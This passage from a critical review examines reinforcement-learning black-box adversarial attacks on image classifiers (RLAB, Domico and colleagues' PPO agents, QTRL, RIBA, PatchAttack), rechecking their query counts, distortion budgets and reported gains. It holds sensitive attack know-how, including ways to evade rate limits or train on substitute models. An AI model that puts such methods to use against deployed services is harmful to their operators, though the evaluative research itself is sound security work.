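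The targeted result looks even better, but it is harder to explain. On Inception v3, Sarkar and colleagues list 180 queries and 100% success for RLAB, against 1,112 queries for Square Attack and 2,447 for CG-Attack. Compared with the 2023 figures for untargeted attacks on the same network, RLAB needed only about a third more queries to produce a particular wrong label, while Square Attack needed three times as many and CG-Attack almost eighteen times as many. The choice of target could account for this, because the runner-up class is much easier to reach than a random one. Sarkar and colleagues don't explain how they chose the targets, and they don't report distances for the targeted results.

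### Rivals measured under other rules

The rivals' figures come from attacks with different distortion limits, some measured in L2 and others in L-infinity. LeBA's L2 distance of 16.37 is more than three times RLAB's maximum. RLAB was limited to 3,500 queries and its rivals to 10,000, which Sarkar and colleagues present as a point in RLAB's favor.

At least some of the numbers appear to come from other papers. Guo and colleagues published the figure of 1,665 queries for SimBA in 2019. The Square Attack figures do not match the budgets printed beside them. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 1,100 queries and a 7.1% failure rate for Square Attack with an L2 budget of 5 on Inception v3. The RLAB workshop papers list 351.9 queries and a 0.6% failure rate for the same attack and network, which suggests a looser budget. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, the L-infinity version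 needed an average of only 73 queries, fewer than half of RLAB's 178.

Parts of this comparison favor RLAB's rivals. Square Attack had a looser budget, which makes an attack easier, so it would probably need more queries at an L2 distance of 5. RLAB also succeeded on every image, so its average query count includes the hard cases, while most rivals' averages leave some out.

RLAB's reported L-infinity figure of 0.07, which Sarkar and colleagues call marginally higher than the rivals' 0.05, seems too low. The noise has a variance of 0.005, so its standard deviation is 0.071, and about a third of the values drawn from a bell curve lie more than one standard deviation from the center. A 2-by-2 patch has 12 color values, so even one noisy patch would nearly always contain a change larger than 0.07. The true maximum is probably several times higher, unless the program cuts off large values in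 a way Sarkar and colleagues do not mention.

### Interchangeable distortions

Sarkar and colleagues call RLAB a platform because users can supply their own distortion, or filter. The loop stays the same and only the change applied to each patch differs. They tested four filters on ResNet-50:

| Filter | What it does to a patch | Average queries | Average L2 | Maximum L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | adds random noise with variance 0.005 | 166 | 2.48 | 4.74 |
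| Brightness | darkens it by 0.1 | 266 | 3.93 | 6.94 |
| Gaussian blur | blurs it with a standard deviation of 1 | 201 | 5.33 | 9.3 |
| Dead pixels | drops half of its pixels | 75 | 13.58 | 21.16 |

All four filters reached a 100% success rate. This is less impressive than it sounds because RLAB limits the number of steps but not the distance, so it can keep adding distortion until the label flips, however far the image has moved. Under an L2 budget of 5, only the noise filter would be certain to keep its 100% success rate. The dead-pixel filter needed the fewest queries because each step changes the image so much, and its average distance is well over that budget.

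The agent can also mix filters. At each step it picks a filter and then the numbers of patches. Each filter's strength is set so that all filters add about the same L2 distance. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Visual Explanation for Black Box Image, Video, and ECG Signal*, show one mixed attack that took 176 steps and ended at a distance of 4.45, but they do not report how mixed attacks perform on average.

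Stronger noise makes the attack faster. It took 981 queries at a tenth of the usual variance and 123 at twice the usual variance. The distances are harder to interpret because the figure for the usual setting changed between versions. In the 2023 results, its average distance was 4.01, close to the 4.42 of the weakest noise. In the 2025 table it is 2.48, while the distances for every other noise level are unchanged. The table of patch sizes has the same pattern. The 2025 version seems to compare a new run at the usual setting with old runs at all the others, so the advantage of that setting in distance may partly reflect some other change to the program.

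### What counts as a query

The figure of 178 depends on what Sarkar and colleagues count as a query. The obvious way to learn how the classifier reacts to distortion in each of 12,544 patches is to make 12,544 copies of the image, distort a different patch in each, and run the victim model on all of them. If each copy counts as a query, the first step alone uses 31 times as many queries as the 401 listed for Square Attack, and more than RLAB's own limit of 3,500. Repeating the test at all 178 steps would take about 2.2 million queries per image, not counting the tests of restored patches or the clean-up. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues cited, one image would cost about $5,400 instead of 43 cents.

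Sarkar and colleagues describe the test as "a fully parallelized one-shot filter operation on an image" that takes a few GPU cycles. Adding the noise could be that fast, but evaluating the results cannot be, since ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications for a single image. The program also couldn't distort all the patches together and evaluate the image once, because a single set of class probabilities would not show which patches were responsible for the change. A GPU can evaluate many copies of the image in parallel, but each copy still counts as a query.

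The published query counts seem to be counts of steps. In the training procedure, a counter rises by one per step and stops at 3,500, which is also the query limit. In 2024, Sarkar and colleagues described the budget as a maximum number of steps. In their patent application, *Reinforcement Learning Agent to Measure Robustness of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2024), the sensitivities depend on how the victim model classifies the image with distortions added and removed, so calculating them requires running that model.

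The distances support the same reading. Noise with a variance of 0.005 on 12 color values has a squared L2 norm of about 0.06. If each step adds a net of one noisy patch, as in the 2023 design, 178 steps give a distance of roughly √(178 × 0.06), or 3.3, which lies between the published averages of 2.48 and 4.01. For patches of 32 by 32 pixels, this estimate gives 42, the same order of magnitude as the published 63.

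The results for different patch sizes show how much the count could matter. The last column assumes that the program tests every patch at every step.

| Patch size | Patches per image | Published queries | Average L2 | Implied evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12,544 | 178 | 2.48 | 2,232,832 |
| 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 197 | 11.29 | 617,792 |
| 8 × 8 | 784 | 188 | 17.52 | 147,392 |
| 16 × 16 | 196 | 133 | 32.16 | 26,068 |
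| 32 × 32 | 49 | 114 | 63.45 | 5,586 |

Small patches keep the image by far the closest to the original and add only a few dozen queries by the published count, but they need 400 times as many evaluations as the largest patches. Even with the largest patches, the attack would need over ten times as many evaluations as the 401 listed for Square Attack, and it would leave the image more than twelve times as far from the original as an L2 budget of 5 allows.

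The total could be lower than 2.2 million evaluations. Sarkar and colleagues (2023) write that they run the test at every step, but their printed training procedure runs it only once per image, before the loop begins. If the test runs once, an average attack would take 12,544 evaluations for the test and 178 for the steps, or 12,722 in total. The amount of computation needed for training also suggests a lower total. Testing every patch at every step on 80% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 40,000 images, would take around 90 billion evaluations, which is a very large number for the eight-GPU servers the group used. They may have trained on fewer images or tested the patches less often.

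Even 12,722 queries is more than the 10,000 that the competing attacks were allowed. On CIFAR-10, whose smaller images have 256 patches, one round of tests would take more than four times the published average of 60 queries.

*How RLAB Works*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's public documentation for the code, describes the grid, the sensitivity analysis and the two actions, but not how the company counts queries. The 2.2 million figure therefore remains an inference from the published method. Logging how many images the victim model evaluates during one attack would provide a measured figure.

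The number of queries matters less to someone testing their own classifier, who pays for computing time and not for queries. The software supports this use most directly. The example command in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Usage* loads the victim model and its weights from local files, although the package's main page, *Trust-ML*, advertises that RLAB needs only black-box access. But an owner with the weights can also compute a gradient, which takes about as much computation as three evaluations and estimates how sensitive the classifier is to each of the 150,528 numbers in the image. This provides most of the information that RLAB gets by testing 12,544 patches.

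## Attack policies that carry experience from image to image

Domico and colleagues' agent has no test for sensitive patches like RLAB's, so its policy must choose which values in the image to change. Any information it has about the victim model's weak points must come from attacking earlier images.

The policy is a neural network trained with PPO. An EfficientNet, a compact image-recognition network, extracts features from the current image, and a few small layers turn them into a probability distribution over actions. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the network had ten outputs, compared with AutoAttacker's 784. Ten outputs are enough for a position and an amount for each of the five values that an action changes.

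### Two acceptance rules

Domico and colleagues built one agent for each of the two usual goals of an attack. Both agents use f(x), the logarithm of the probability that the victim model gives to the correct class. The original image is x₀, the image after t steps is xₜ, and the altered image that the agent proposes next is x′.

The maximum-loss agent works within an L2 budget of 0.3. The program shrinks any larger change to fit and then applies this rule:

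keep x′ if f(xₜ) − f(x′) > 0

The reward is the same difference, or zero if the program discards the change.

The shrinking also lets the agent revise earlier choices without the separate restoring action that RLAB uses. If each step changes five new values by the full 0.05, the agent uses up the norm budget of 0.30 in about eight steps. From then on, each such step would raise the norm to 0.32, so the program multiplies every change by 0.94 to bring it back to 0.30. After ten more accepted steps, the earliest changes are about half their original size.

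The minimum-norm agent has no fixed budget. Its rule subtracts a charge for any increase in distance from the original:

keep x′ if [f(xₜ) − f(x′)] − c · [‖x′ − x₀‖ − ‖xₜ − x₀‖] > 0

The weight c is 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on the second dataset. The reward should be the left-hand side of this rule, but the printed formula applies c to the probability term instead of the distance. Suppose a step lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.80 to 0.75 and adds 0.05 to the distance. With c at 0.01, the acceptance rule gives 0.0645 − 0.0005 = 0.064, so the program keeps the change. The printed formula gives 0.0006 − 0.05 = −0.049, a negative reward for a step that the rule accepts. The paper's later discussion of c agrees with the acceptance rule, so the results below assume that c weights distance. The printed formula may be left over from the March 2025 version, in which a higher c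 led to more distortion.

Even a small c can block an attack on a very confident classifier. If the correct class starts with a probability of 0.9999, a full-strength first step on CIFAR-10 adds 0.112 to the distance, which brings a penalty of 0.0011. The program then rejects the step unless the probability drops below about 0.9988. This may partly explain why the minimum-norm agent did so poorly against the most accurate victim model.

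### Better proposals for a random search

Like Square Attack, the agent keeps a change only if it immediately lowers the probability of the correct class. Its policy can therefore improve on random search only by proposing better changes. It can tailor these changes to the image and to the victim model's current output. It can also favor changes that make later ones more effective, as long as they also help immediately.

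Domico and colleagues go too far in calling attacks that improve with experience "a capability not currently available in existing work". Kulkarni's agent and AutoAttacker had already trained across many images, and *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) had trained Square Attack itself to make better proposals. In that version, two tiny networks choose the size and color of each square. Their only inputs are how far the attack has progressed and how often recent squares have helped. An early success, for instance, leads to larger squares for longer.

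Yatsura and colleagues trained these networks using the gradients of their own classifier, then used them unchanged in attacks on other models. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers designed to resist attacks. With 500 queries per image, the learned version left 4.3 percentage points fewer images correctly classified than the better of two hand-tuned versions of Square Attack. With 5,000 queries, the average advantage shrank to 0.4 points. Although the networks were trained only on CIFAR-10 images, they also improved targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. After 2,500 queries, Square Attack had failed on 62.5% of the images, compared with 27.8% for the learned version.

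Learned proposals can therefore help a lot when queries are scarce, and training them doesn't require the victim model. Domico and colleagues' policy, by contrast, takes the image itself as input and learns only from the victim's outputs, without gradients.

### What training changed

Domico and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. The victim models were ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 94.7% to 97.9%. The agents trained on half of each dataset's test images and then attacked the other half, 5,000 unseen images for CIFAR-10 and 13,016 for SVHN. Each agent received 1,200 policy updates, and the group repeated every training run with three random seeds.

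The maximum-loss agent's success rate rose by as much as 13.2%, on VGG-16. Its average number of queries fell by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% on SVHN. The minimum-norm agent became faster only against VGG-16, by 6.6%. On unseen images, every agent's success rate stayed within four percentage points of its rate on the training images, so the policies had not just memorized those images.

By the end of training, the maximum-loss agent fooled VGG-16 on about 62% of the training images, averaged over the two datasets. It started at about 48% if the 13.2% gain is in percentage points, or about 54% if the gain is relative. Square Attack averaged 54.5% against the same network. The untrained policy's proposals were close to random, so most of the agent's success comes from the keep-if-better rule, and training adds a modest improvement.

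### The 17% headline

The table gives success rates and average queries per successful attack on the unseen images. The average L2 norm was 0.30 for every attack except the minimum-norm agent, whose norm appears in brackets.

| Victim model and dataset | Maximum-loss agent | Minimum-norm agent | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 59%, 315 | 62%, 155 (0.35) | 53%, 335 | 31%, 681 | 44%, 635 |
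| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64%, 259 | 55%, 103 (0.29) | 61%, 350 | 36%, 637 | 47%, 662 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 28%, 332 | 17%, 148 (0.12) | 31%, 344 | 13%, 904 | 8%, 516 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 45%, 285 | 53%, 249 (0.36) | 48%, 263 | 30%, 705 | 39%, 556 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 60%, 255 | 65%, 186 (0.42) | 48%, 273 | 38%, 639 | 46%, 537 |
| ViT-B/16, SVHN | 32%, 344 | 18%, 192 (0.18) | 29%, 262 | 12%, 923 | 14%, 589 |

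Domico and colleagues report up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries. These figures match the results of the minimum-norm agent against VGG-16 on SVHN. The agent succeeded on 65% of the images with 186 queries, while Square Attack succeeded on 48% with 273. But the agent's average change to the images was 0.42, 40% larger than Square Attack's, so this comparison doesn't show how much the policy itself contributed.

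At equal distortion, the maximum-loss agent's success rate on the same network is 12 percentage points higher than Square Attack's, with 7% fewer queries. This is still a good result, but it is the agent's best. Over all six cases, the agent's success rate averages 48% and Square Attack's 45%. The agent succeeds more often and uses fewer queries in three cases. It succeeds less often against ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, and against ResNet-50 on SVHN it succeeds less often and uses more queries.

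The agents' wide margins over HopSkipJump are weak evidence that learning helps, because HopSkipJump sees only labels while the agents see every class probability. Bandits does see the probabilities, and the maximum-loss agent beats it in every comparison, but so does Square Attack.

The March 2025 version shows how much the distortion rules matter. Its agents' success rate against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 averaged 82.2% over the last 100 attacks of training, compared with 69.1% for Square Attack. The average distances were nearly equal, at 0.411 and 0.425, but the maximum-loss agent had a budget of 0.5, while the two Square Attack runs had budgets of 0.40 and 0.45. The agent could therefore make small changes to easy images and larger ones to hard images while keeping a similar average distance. When both attacks had a budget of 0.3 in the revised version, the agents' lead on this type of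 network fell from 13 points to 6.

The absolute success rates may also be slightly too high. Domico and colleagues write that with a budget of zero, the success rate corresponds to the victim model's ordinary error rate. This suggests that they count an attack as successful even if the model already mislabeled the original image, which could raise the success rate by as much as 5.3 percentage points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the attacks would not change if they used the same counting rule for all of them.

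### When training pays for itself

The query counts in the table omit everything the agent spent on training. Ma and Feng (2025), in *Query-Efficient Two-Phase Reinforcement Learning Framework for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give a formula for the number of attacks after which training has paid for itself:

break-even point = training cost / (cost per query × queries saved per attack)

Domico and colleagues don't report how many queries it took to train their agent, but their settings allow a rough estimate. PPO collects a batch of steps before it updates the policy, and here each step is one query. They used Stable-Baselines3, whose default batch is 2,048 steps according to *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*. At that size, 1,200 updates take 2,457,600 queries. Against VGG-16 on SVHN, the maximum-loss agent saves 18 queries per successful attack compared with Square Attack, so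 it would need about 137,000 successful attacks to break even, more than ten times the number of unseen images in the experiment. At $2.40 per thousand queries, training would cost about $5,900 and each successful attack would save about four cents.

The estimate depends on what Domico and colleagues mean by an update. The library's update counter rises by one for each pass over a batch, and the library makes ten passes per batch by default. The batch size also grows with the number of environment copies running in parallel. The March 2025 version lists 4,096 steps and 32 copies, while the revised version lists neither. The last column of the next table uses the agent's largest saving at equal distortion, which was 91 queries against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

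| Meaning of one update | Training queries | Attacks to break even, 18 saved | Attacks to break even, 91 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten passes over 2,048 steps | 245,760 | 13,700 | 2,700 |
| One batch of 2,048 steps | 2,457,600 | 137,000 | 27,000 |
| One batch of 4,096 steps in each of 32 copies | 157,286,400 | 8.7 million | 1.7 million |

The March experiments provide a rough check. Training lasted 5,000 attacks, and the median number of queries per attack fell from 1,279 at the start to 831 at the end, which implies a total of about 4 to 6 million queries. A total in the millions therefore seems more likely than either extreme.

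The agent's advantage over Square Attack grows when failed attacks are counted. If every failure used 1,000 queries, a plausible limit given that the highest average in the results is 923, the agent would average 553 queries per image against VGG-16 on SVHN, compared with 651 for Square Attack. The saving would rise to 98 queries, and the break-even point in the middle row would fall from 137,000 attacks to about 25,000. The agent would also have fooled more of the images, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

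Domico and colleagues suggest two ways for an attacker to handle the queries needed for training. The attacker could query the victim slowly to avoid detection, or train the agent on a substitute model built from known training data, and then use the trained agent freely. Slow querying might get past a rate limit, but the attacker would still make and pay for the same number of queries. Training on a substitute would require no queries to the victim, and the results of Yatsura and colleagues show that some learned proposals carry over to other models. However, their networks received only information about the attack's progress. A policy that also reads the image and the victim's probabilities may learn behavior that works on only one model. Domico and colleagues did not test a trained agent on a second victim and suggest such adaptation as future work.

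Krone and colleagues object that a separate training phase departs from the usual aim of a black-box attack, which is to alter each image independently with as few queries as possible. The objection is decisive for someone with a single image to attack, but it matters less for someone who attacks the same service for months, the kind of attacker Domico and colleagues have in mind.

### QTRL, an agent that edits a compressed image

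Ma and Feng also train their agent before attacking, but it edits a compressed version of the image instead of the pixels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 values to 384. At each step, the agent raises or lowers one of these values by a fixed amount or leaves it unchanged. The 1,152 possible actions are few enough for a variant of deep Q-learning. The autoencoder then reconstructs an image from the edited values, and the victim model classifies it.

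Training has two phases. In the first, the agent learns to fool the classifier by any means. Its reward is

η₁ · (p − p_best) + η₂ · success

where p is the highest probability of any wrong class, p_best is the highest value that p has reached so far in the attack, and success is 1 if the label has flipped and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10 the weights η₁ and η₂ are 1 and 3. Comparing p with the previous best prevents the agent from collecting rewards by moving back and forth. If p rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the agent earns 0.15. If p then drops to 0.20 and climbs back, the agent loses 0.15 and regains nothing.

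The second phase adds a reward for keeping the image close to the original, measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM). This index compares local brightness, contrast and texture, and equals 1 for identical images. On CIFAR-10, the agent receives a bonus when SSIM is above 0.95 and a penalty when it is below 0.85. Throughout training, the program also stores images on which the attack failed and trains on them again later. In the second phase, it also stores images that fooled the classifier but looked too different from the original.

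On MNIST, QTRL fooled both victim models on every image, with averages of about 13 and 11 queries. On CIFAR-10, it reached 99.5% success against a ResNet-32 with an average of 4.65 queries, and 99.7% against a VGG-19 with 4.25. These CIFAR-10 figures come from the paper's tables, while its text gives 99.1% and 4.70 queries for ResNet-32 and 99.3% and 6.03 for VGG-19. Ma and Feng compare the ResNet-32 result with 60 queries for RLAB and 353 for SimBA, but they took those two figures from the RLAB group's paper, which reports them for attacks on a ResNet-50. Ma and Feng also trained a separate network for each of the ten classes.

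The main difficulty with QTRL is how much it changes the images. Ma and Feng report no L2 or L-infinity norm, so readers cannot compare the size of these changes with those of other attacks. The average similarity on CIFAR-10 was 0.765 for ResNet-32 and 0.738 for VGG-19, both well below 0.85, where the agent's penalty begins.

Some of that difference may come from the autoencoder. The victim model receives a reconstruction from 384 numbers rather than the original picture with a small change added, and that reconstruction has lost detail before the agent does anything. If the classifier mislabels many unedited reconstructions, the agent has little left to do, and a handful of queries would be enough. Reconstructing every image without edits and counting the errors would test this, but Ma and Feng don't report such a control.

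The transfer results fit this suspicion. Images made to fool VGG-19 also fooled ResNet-32 in 99.3% of cases, and images made to fool ResNet-32 also fooled VGG-19 in 98.4%. Damage that makes an image hard for any classifier to recognize could produce such rates more easily than a weakness specific to one network.

Ma and Feng credit the two-phase design for much of QTRL's performance. Their own comparison on ResNet-32 suggests that its contribution is small:

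| Training on CIFAR-10 | Success rate | Average similarity | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phases, after the first | 95.9% | 0.715 | 11.41 |
| Two phases, after the second | 99.5% | 0.765 | 4.65 |
| Attack reward only, throughout | 99.0% | 0.746 | 5.06 |
| Attack and similarity rewards, throughout | 98.4% | 0.758 | 5.28 |

The first two rows show a large improvement, but the agent that never received a similarity reward achieved most of it too. Ma and Feng kept the other settings the same, so it presumably trained for just as long. If so, longer training explains about 94% of the drop in queries and more than half of the gain in similarity. The remaining differences are small compared with the variation between classes, since the finished agent needed 2.10 queries for cars and 11.94 for dogs.

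## Agents trained afresh on each image

An agent that learns on a single image avoids the separate training phase, which probably took Domico and colleagues millions of queries. It starts with no knowledge of the victim model, learns from the queries it makes during the attack, and is no longer needed once the label changes. Its query count includes all of its learning, so it can be compared directly with Square Attack's. The attacker needs no training images and loses nothing if the victim model is replaced between attacks.

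The drawback is that the agent must learn something useful within about a hundred queries, whereas reinforcement learning usually takes thousands or millions. Krone and colleagues do this in RIBA (reinforcement learning inspired black-box adversarial attack) by simplifying the problem so much that little of ordinary reinforcement learning remains.

### RIBA step by step

For a CIFAR-10 image x, the agent's action is a list δ of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image. The program converts the list into an altered image:

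altered image = clip(x + ε · tanh(δ), 0, 1)

Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no value can change by more than the L-infinity budget ε. An entry of 0.5 in δ uses 46% of the budget for that value, and an entry of 3 uses 99.5%.

The agent consists of an actor and a critic. The actor is a table of 6,144 numbers, a mean μ and a spread σ for each entry of δ, and it draws each entry from the corresponding normal distribution. The critic is a neural network that takes δ and predicts its reward. It has one hidden layer of six units and about 18,000 weights.

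The reward is the log probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. If "cat" is correct with a probability of 0.90 and "dog" has 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05/0.90) = −2.89. At 0.60 and 0.30 it is −0.69. An attack goes like this:

1. Try five random perturbations on the victim model and store each one with its reward in a replay buffer.
2. Draw a perturbation from the actor and query the victim. Stop if the label is wrong.
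3. Otherwise, store the perturbation and its reward.
4. Update the critic 40 times to bring its predictions closer to the stored rewards.
5. Update the actor 120 times. In each update, draw 650 perturbations, let the critic score them, and shift the means and spreads toward higher scores.
6. Return to step 2, or give up after 10,000 queries.

RIBA saves queries by having the critic score 120 × 650 = 78,000 perturbations between one query and the next, without querying the victim. The updates take roughly 3.5 billion multiplications per query, close to what ResNet-50 needs to classify one image. That hardly matters to someone who pays for every query, but it could nearly double the computation for someone testing their own ResNet-50.

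A critic with six hidden units can model a classifier only crudely. At any point, the direction in which its predicted reward rises fastest is a mix of just six patterns, one for each unit. But the experiments behind the Bandits attack had already shown that a very rough direction can be enough to fool a classifier. The actor can also move quickly in such a direction. With a learning rate of 0.02, its 120 updates can shift a mean by about 2.4 if they all go the same way, which takes a pixel value from no change to 98% of the budget.

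Krone and colleagues based RIBA on soft actor-critic and let it adjust itself toward a target for the actor's entropy, a measure of randomness that here depends only on the spreads. The usual target is minus the number of values in an action, or −3,072. They instead chose −3, based on the three color channels, and the average number of queries fell from 306 to 107. Divided among 3,072 values, a target of −3 corresponds to a spread of about 0.24, as does a target of zero, while the usual target corresponds to about 0.09. The improvement probably came from wider exploration, and the link to color channels is probably a coincidence.

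### A bandit problem

In RIBA, the state is always the original image, because the program adds each new perturbation to the original rather than to the result of the previous attempt. Every episode lasts one step, so the return is a single reward and the discount factor has no effect. RIBA also does not need the slow-moving network copies that AutoAttacker uses to estimate the value of the next state.

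Researchers call a problem with one unchanging state a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler tries machines with unknown payouts, and pulling one lever doesn't change the others. In RIBA, each possible perturbation corresponds to one lever.

RIBA therefore cannot trade a loss now for a larger gain later. Its possible advantage over Square Attack is that its critic learns from every failed query, whereas Square Attack keeps only its best image so far and discards rejected squares. Engineers in other fields would call RIBA's approach surrogate optimization, which means fitting a model that is quick to evaluate to the results so far, searching that model, and testing the best candidate on the real system.

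The NES attack also works with a distribution over perturbations, centered on the current image. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, took this idea most of the way to RIBA. They gave each image its own normal distribution, used tanh to keep pixel values valid, and scored each sample by a log margin like RIBA's. At every round, their attack draws b noise patterns εᵢ, queries the victim with each of the resulting images, and updates the mean:

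μ ← μ − (η / bσ) · Σ f̂ᵢ · εᵢ

Here η is the learning rate and f̂ᵢ is the loss of the i-th sample, rescaled so that the losses in each round have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The update moves the mean toward patterns with a low loss and away from those with a high loss.

| | NES attack | NATTACK | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | the current image | the mean of a distribution | the mean and the spread |
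| Source of the direction | the latest batch of queries | the latest batch of queries | a critic trained on all queries so far |
| Queries per update | one batch | 300 by default | 1, after the first five |

The direction the critic suggests is also roughly a weighted mix of perturbations that the attack has already tried, because training changes the critic's weights mostly by adding multiples of the stored perturbations. RIBA differs from Li and colleagues' method mainly in that it reuses old queries and learns the spread, which they set by trial and error.

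Krone and colleagues do not cite NATTACK, and they compare RIBA only with SimBA and Square Attack on ordinary models. They also did not test a version without the critic. It is therefore unclear how much RIBA's reinforcement learning component contributes. Running NATTACK on the same images with small batches would be a good way to find out.

### Results against Square Attack

Krone and colleagues attacked all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 correctly classified images and a budget of 0.05. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

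| Victim model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
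| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA and Square Attack both fooled the classifier on every image, so their average query counts cover all the images. RIBA needed 27% fewer queries on average. It also had the higher success rate at every lower query limit that Krone and colleagues plotted.

But they tuned RIBA's settings on this same victim model, while they ran the rival attacks with the settings their authors had suggested. With 9,498 test images, RIBA's settings are unlikely to fit only a few particular pictures. They may still suit this network and this image size unusually well, so ImageNet is the fairer test.

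RIBA's results against ViT-B/16 and Inception v3 are mixed. The abstract reports a 22.5% lower median query count against ViT-B/16 but omits the average, which was 52% higher than Square Attack's. Against Inception v3, Square Attack had the better median, average and success rate. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages on Inception v3 are about 260 for Square Attack and 317 for RIBA.

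Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's low median on Inception v3 to its initial stripes, which suit convolutional networks. They argue that RIBA does better on difficult images, citing the 5% of images that took the most queries on Inception v3. On these, Square Attack averaged 2,779 queries (median 2,442) and RIBA averaged 2,069 (median 1,484). It is unclear whether both attacks were compared on the same images or each on its own slowest 5%.

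RIBA's lead on difficult images also depends on leaving out failures. RIBA failed on eight of the 1,000 images and Square Attack on four. If these are added to the slowest 5%, again counted as 10,000 queries each, the average rises to about 3,160 queries for RIBA and 3,310 for Square Attack, and RIBA's lead shrinks from 26% to 5%.

On ViT-B/16, the pattern is the opposite, with RIBA faster than Square Attack on typical images and slower on difficult ones. Half of RIBA's successful attacks took 79 queries or fewer, so the slower half must have averaged at least 543 to produce an overall average of 311. By the same reasoning, the slower half of Square Attack's successes averaged at most about 407. RIBA's advantage on difficult images therefore doesn't carry over from one network to the other.

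Coarse perturbations may be the only reason RIBA fails on some images. To save computation, it produces a 32-by-32 perturbation and enlarges it to fit the image, so on ViT-B/16 each value covers a block of about 7 by 7 pixels. For Inception v3, Krone and colleagues first repeat the pattern to fill a 64-by-64 grid because they found that this worked better. They do not report results at full resolution, which would show whether the coarseness explains those failures.

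All three victims were ordinary models. On an adversarially trained one, RIBA's success rate was only 18%.

### The effect of the logarithm

Krone and colleagues also changed one setting at a time and attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images, with three random seeds for each version:

| Version of RIBA | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | 107 |
| Reward without the logarithm | 579 |
| Entropy target of −3,072 | 306 |
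| 20 actor updates per query instead of 120 | 120 |
| 20 random perturbations at the start instead of 5 | 115 |

The logarithm has by far the largest effect. Without it, RIBA would need more than twice as many queries as SimBA. For example, a perturbation might double the victim's probability for "dog" from 0.00001 to 0.00002 while "cat" stays at 0.9999. The difference in log probability then goes from −11.5 to −10.8, while the plain difference in probability goes only from −0.99989 to −0.99988, which the critic can barely distinguish from no change.

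This is because a classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. RIBA's reward subtracts the logarithms of two probabilities, which gives exactly the difference between their raw scores. Raw scores keep changing noticeably even when the classifier is almost certain. Square Attack would gain much less from the logarithm because it only checks whether the margin has shrunk, not by how much.

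The same property makes RIBA depend on precise probabilities. A service that rounds them to two decimal places would report 1.00 for "cat" and 0.00 for everything else. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the attack would get no usable reward until the probability of some wrong class reached 0.005.

The number of actor updates matters less than one might expect from the design. Cutting them from 120 to 20 per query adds only 13 queries.

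### Several perturbations at once

Since no perturbation depends on the result of the one before, RIBA can send several to the victim at once and then train on all the results. The average number of calls to the victim falls from 107 to 24 with batches of eight, and to 13 with batches of 64.

Sending images in batches saves time but uses more queries. Twenty-four batches of eight contain 192 images, and 13 batches of 64 contain 832, nearly eight times as many as RIBA needs when it sends one image at a time. A service that charges per image would cost more to attack this way. Batches help an attacker who has to wait for each response or faces a limit on the number of calls.

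The NES attack and NATTACK both evaluate a batch of perturbations of the same image before each update, so batching on a single image is not unique to RIBA, although Krone and colleagues say it is. Unlike those two attacks, RIBA also works well with a batch of one.

### PatchAttack

Training a new agent for each image dates back to at least 2020, when Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues used it in *PatchAttack* to place visible patches on a picture. The attack has no L2 or L-infinity budget but is designed to cover as little of the image as possible.

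The agent is a recurrent network, which makes a sequence of choices that each depend on the earlier ones. The state consists of the choices so far, together with the image and the victim model. In the simpler version, the actions set the corners and colors of three rectangles. The victim evaluates only the finished arrangement. For an untargeted attack, the reward is

ln(1 − p) − A/σ²

where p is the probability of the correct class, A is the area covered, and σ controls the penalty on area. A targeted attack uses the logarithm of the target class's probability instead of ln(1 − p).

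The stronger version uses fixed-size square patches of texture. For each patch, the agent picks a position on the image, one of 30 textures, and the part of the texture to cut out. If the label hasn't changed when the reward levels off, Yang and colleagues train another agent to add another patch. They had used a VGG-19 network to extract typical patterns from the training images in advance, producing 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attack therefore relies on knowledge from another model and from the victim's likely training data, which the query count doesn't reflect.

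Yang and colleagues also tested random sampling over the same choices, a control that most papers on attack agents lack. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with a limit of 10,000 queries and up to four textured patches, each covering 4% of the image.

| Patches | Search method | Accuracy left | Area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored rectangles | random sampling | 0.20% | 16.88% | 10,000 |
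| Colored rectangles | agent | 0.00% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
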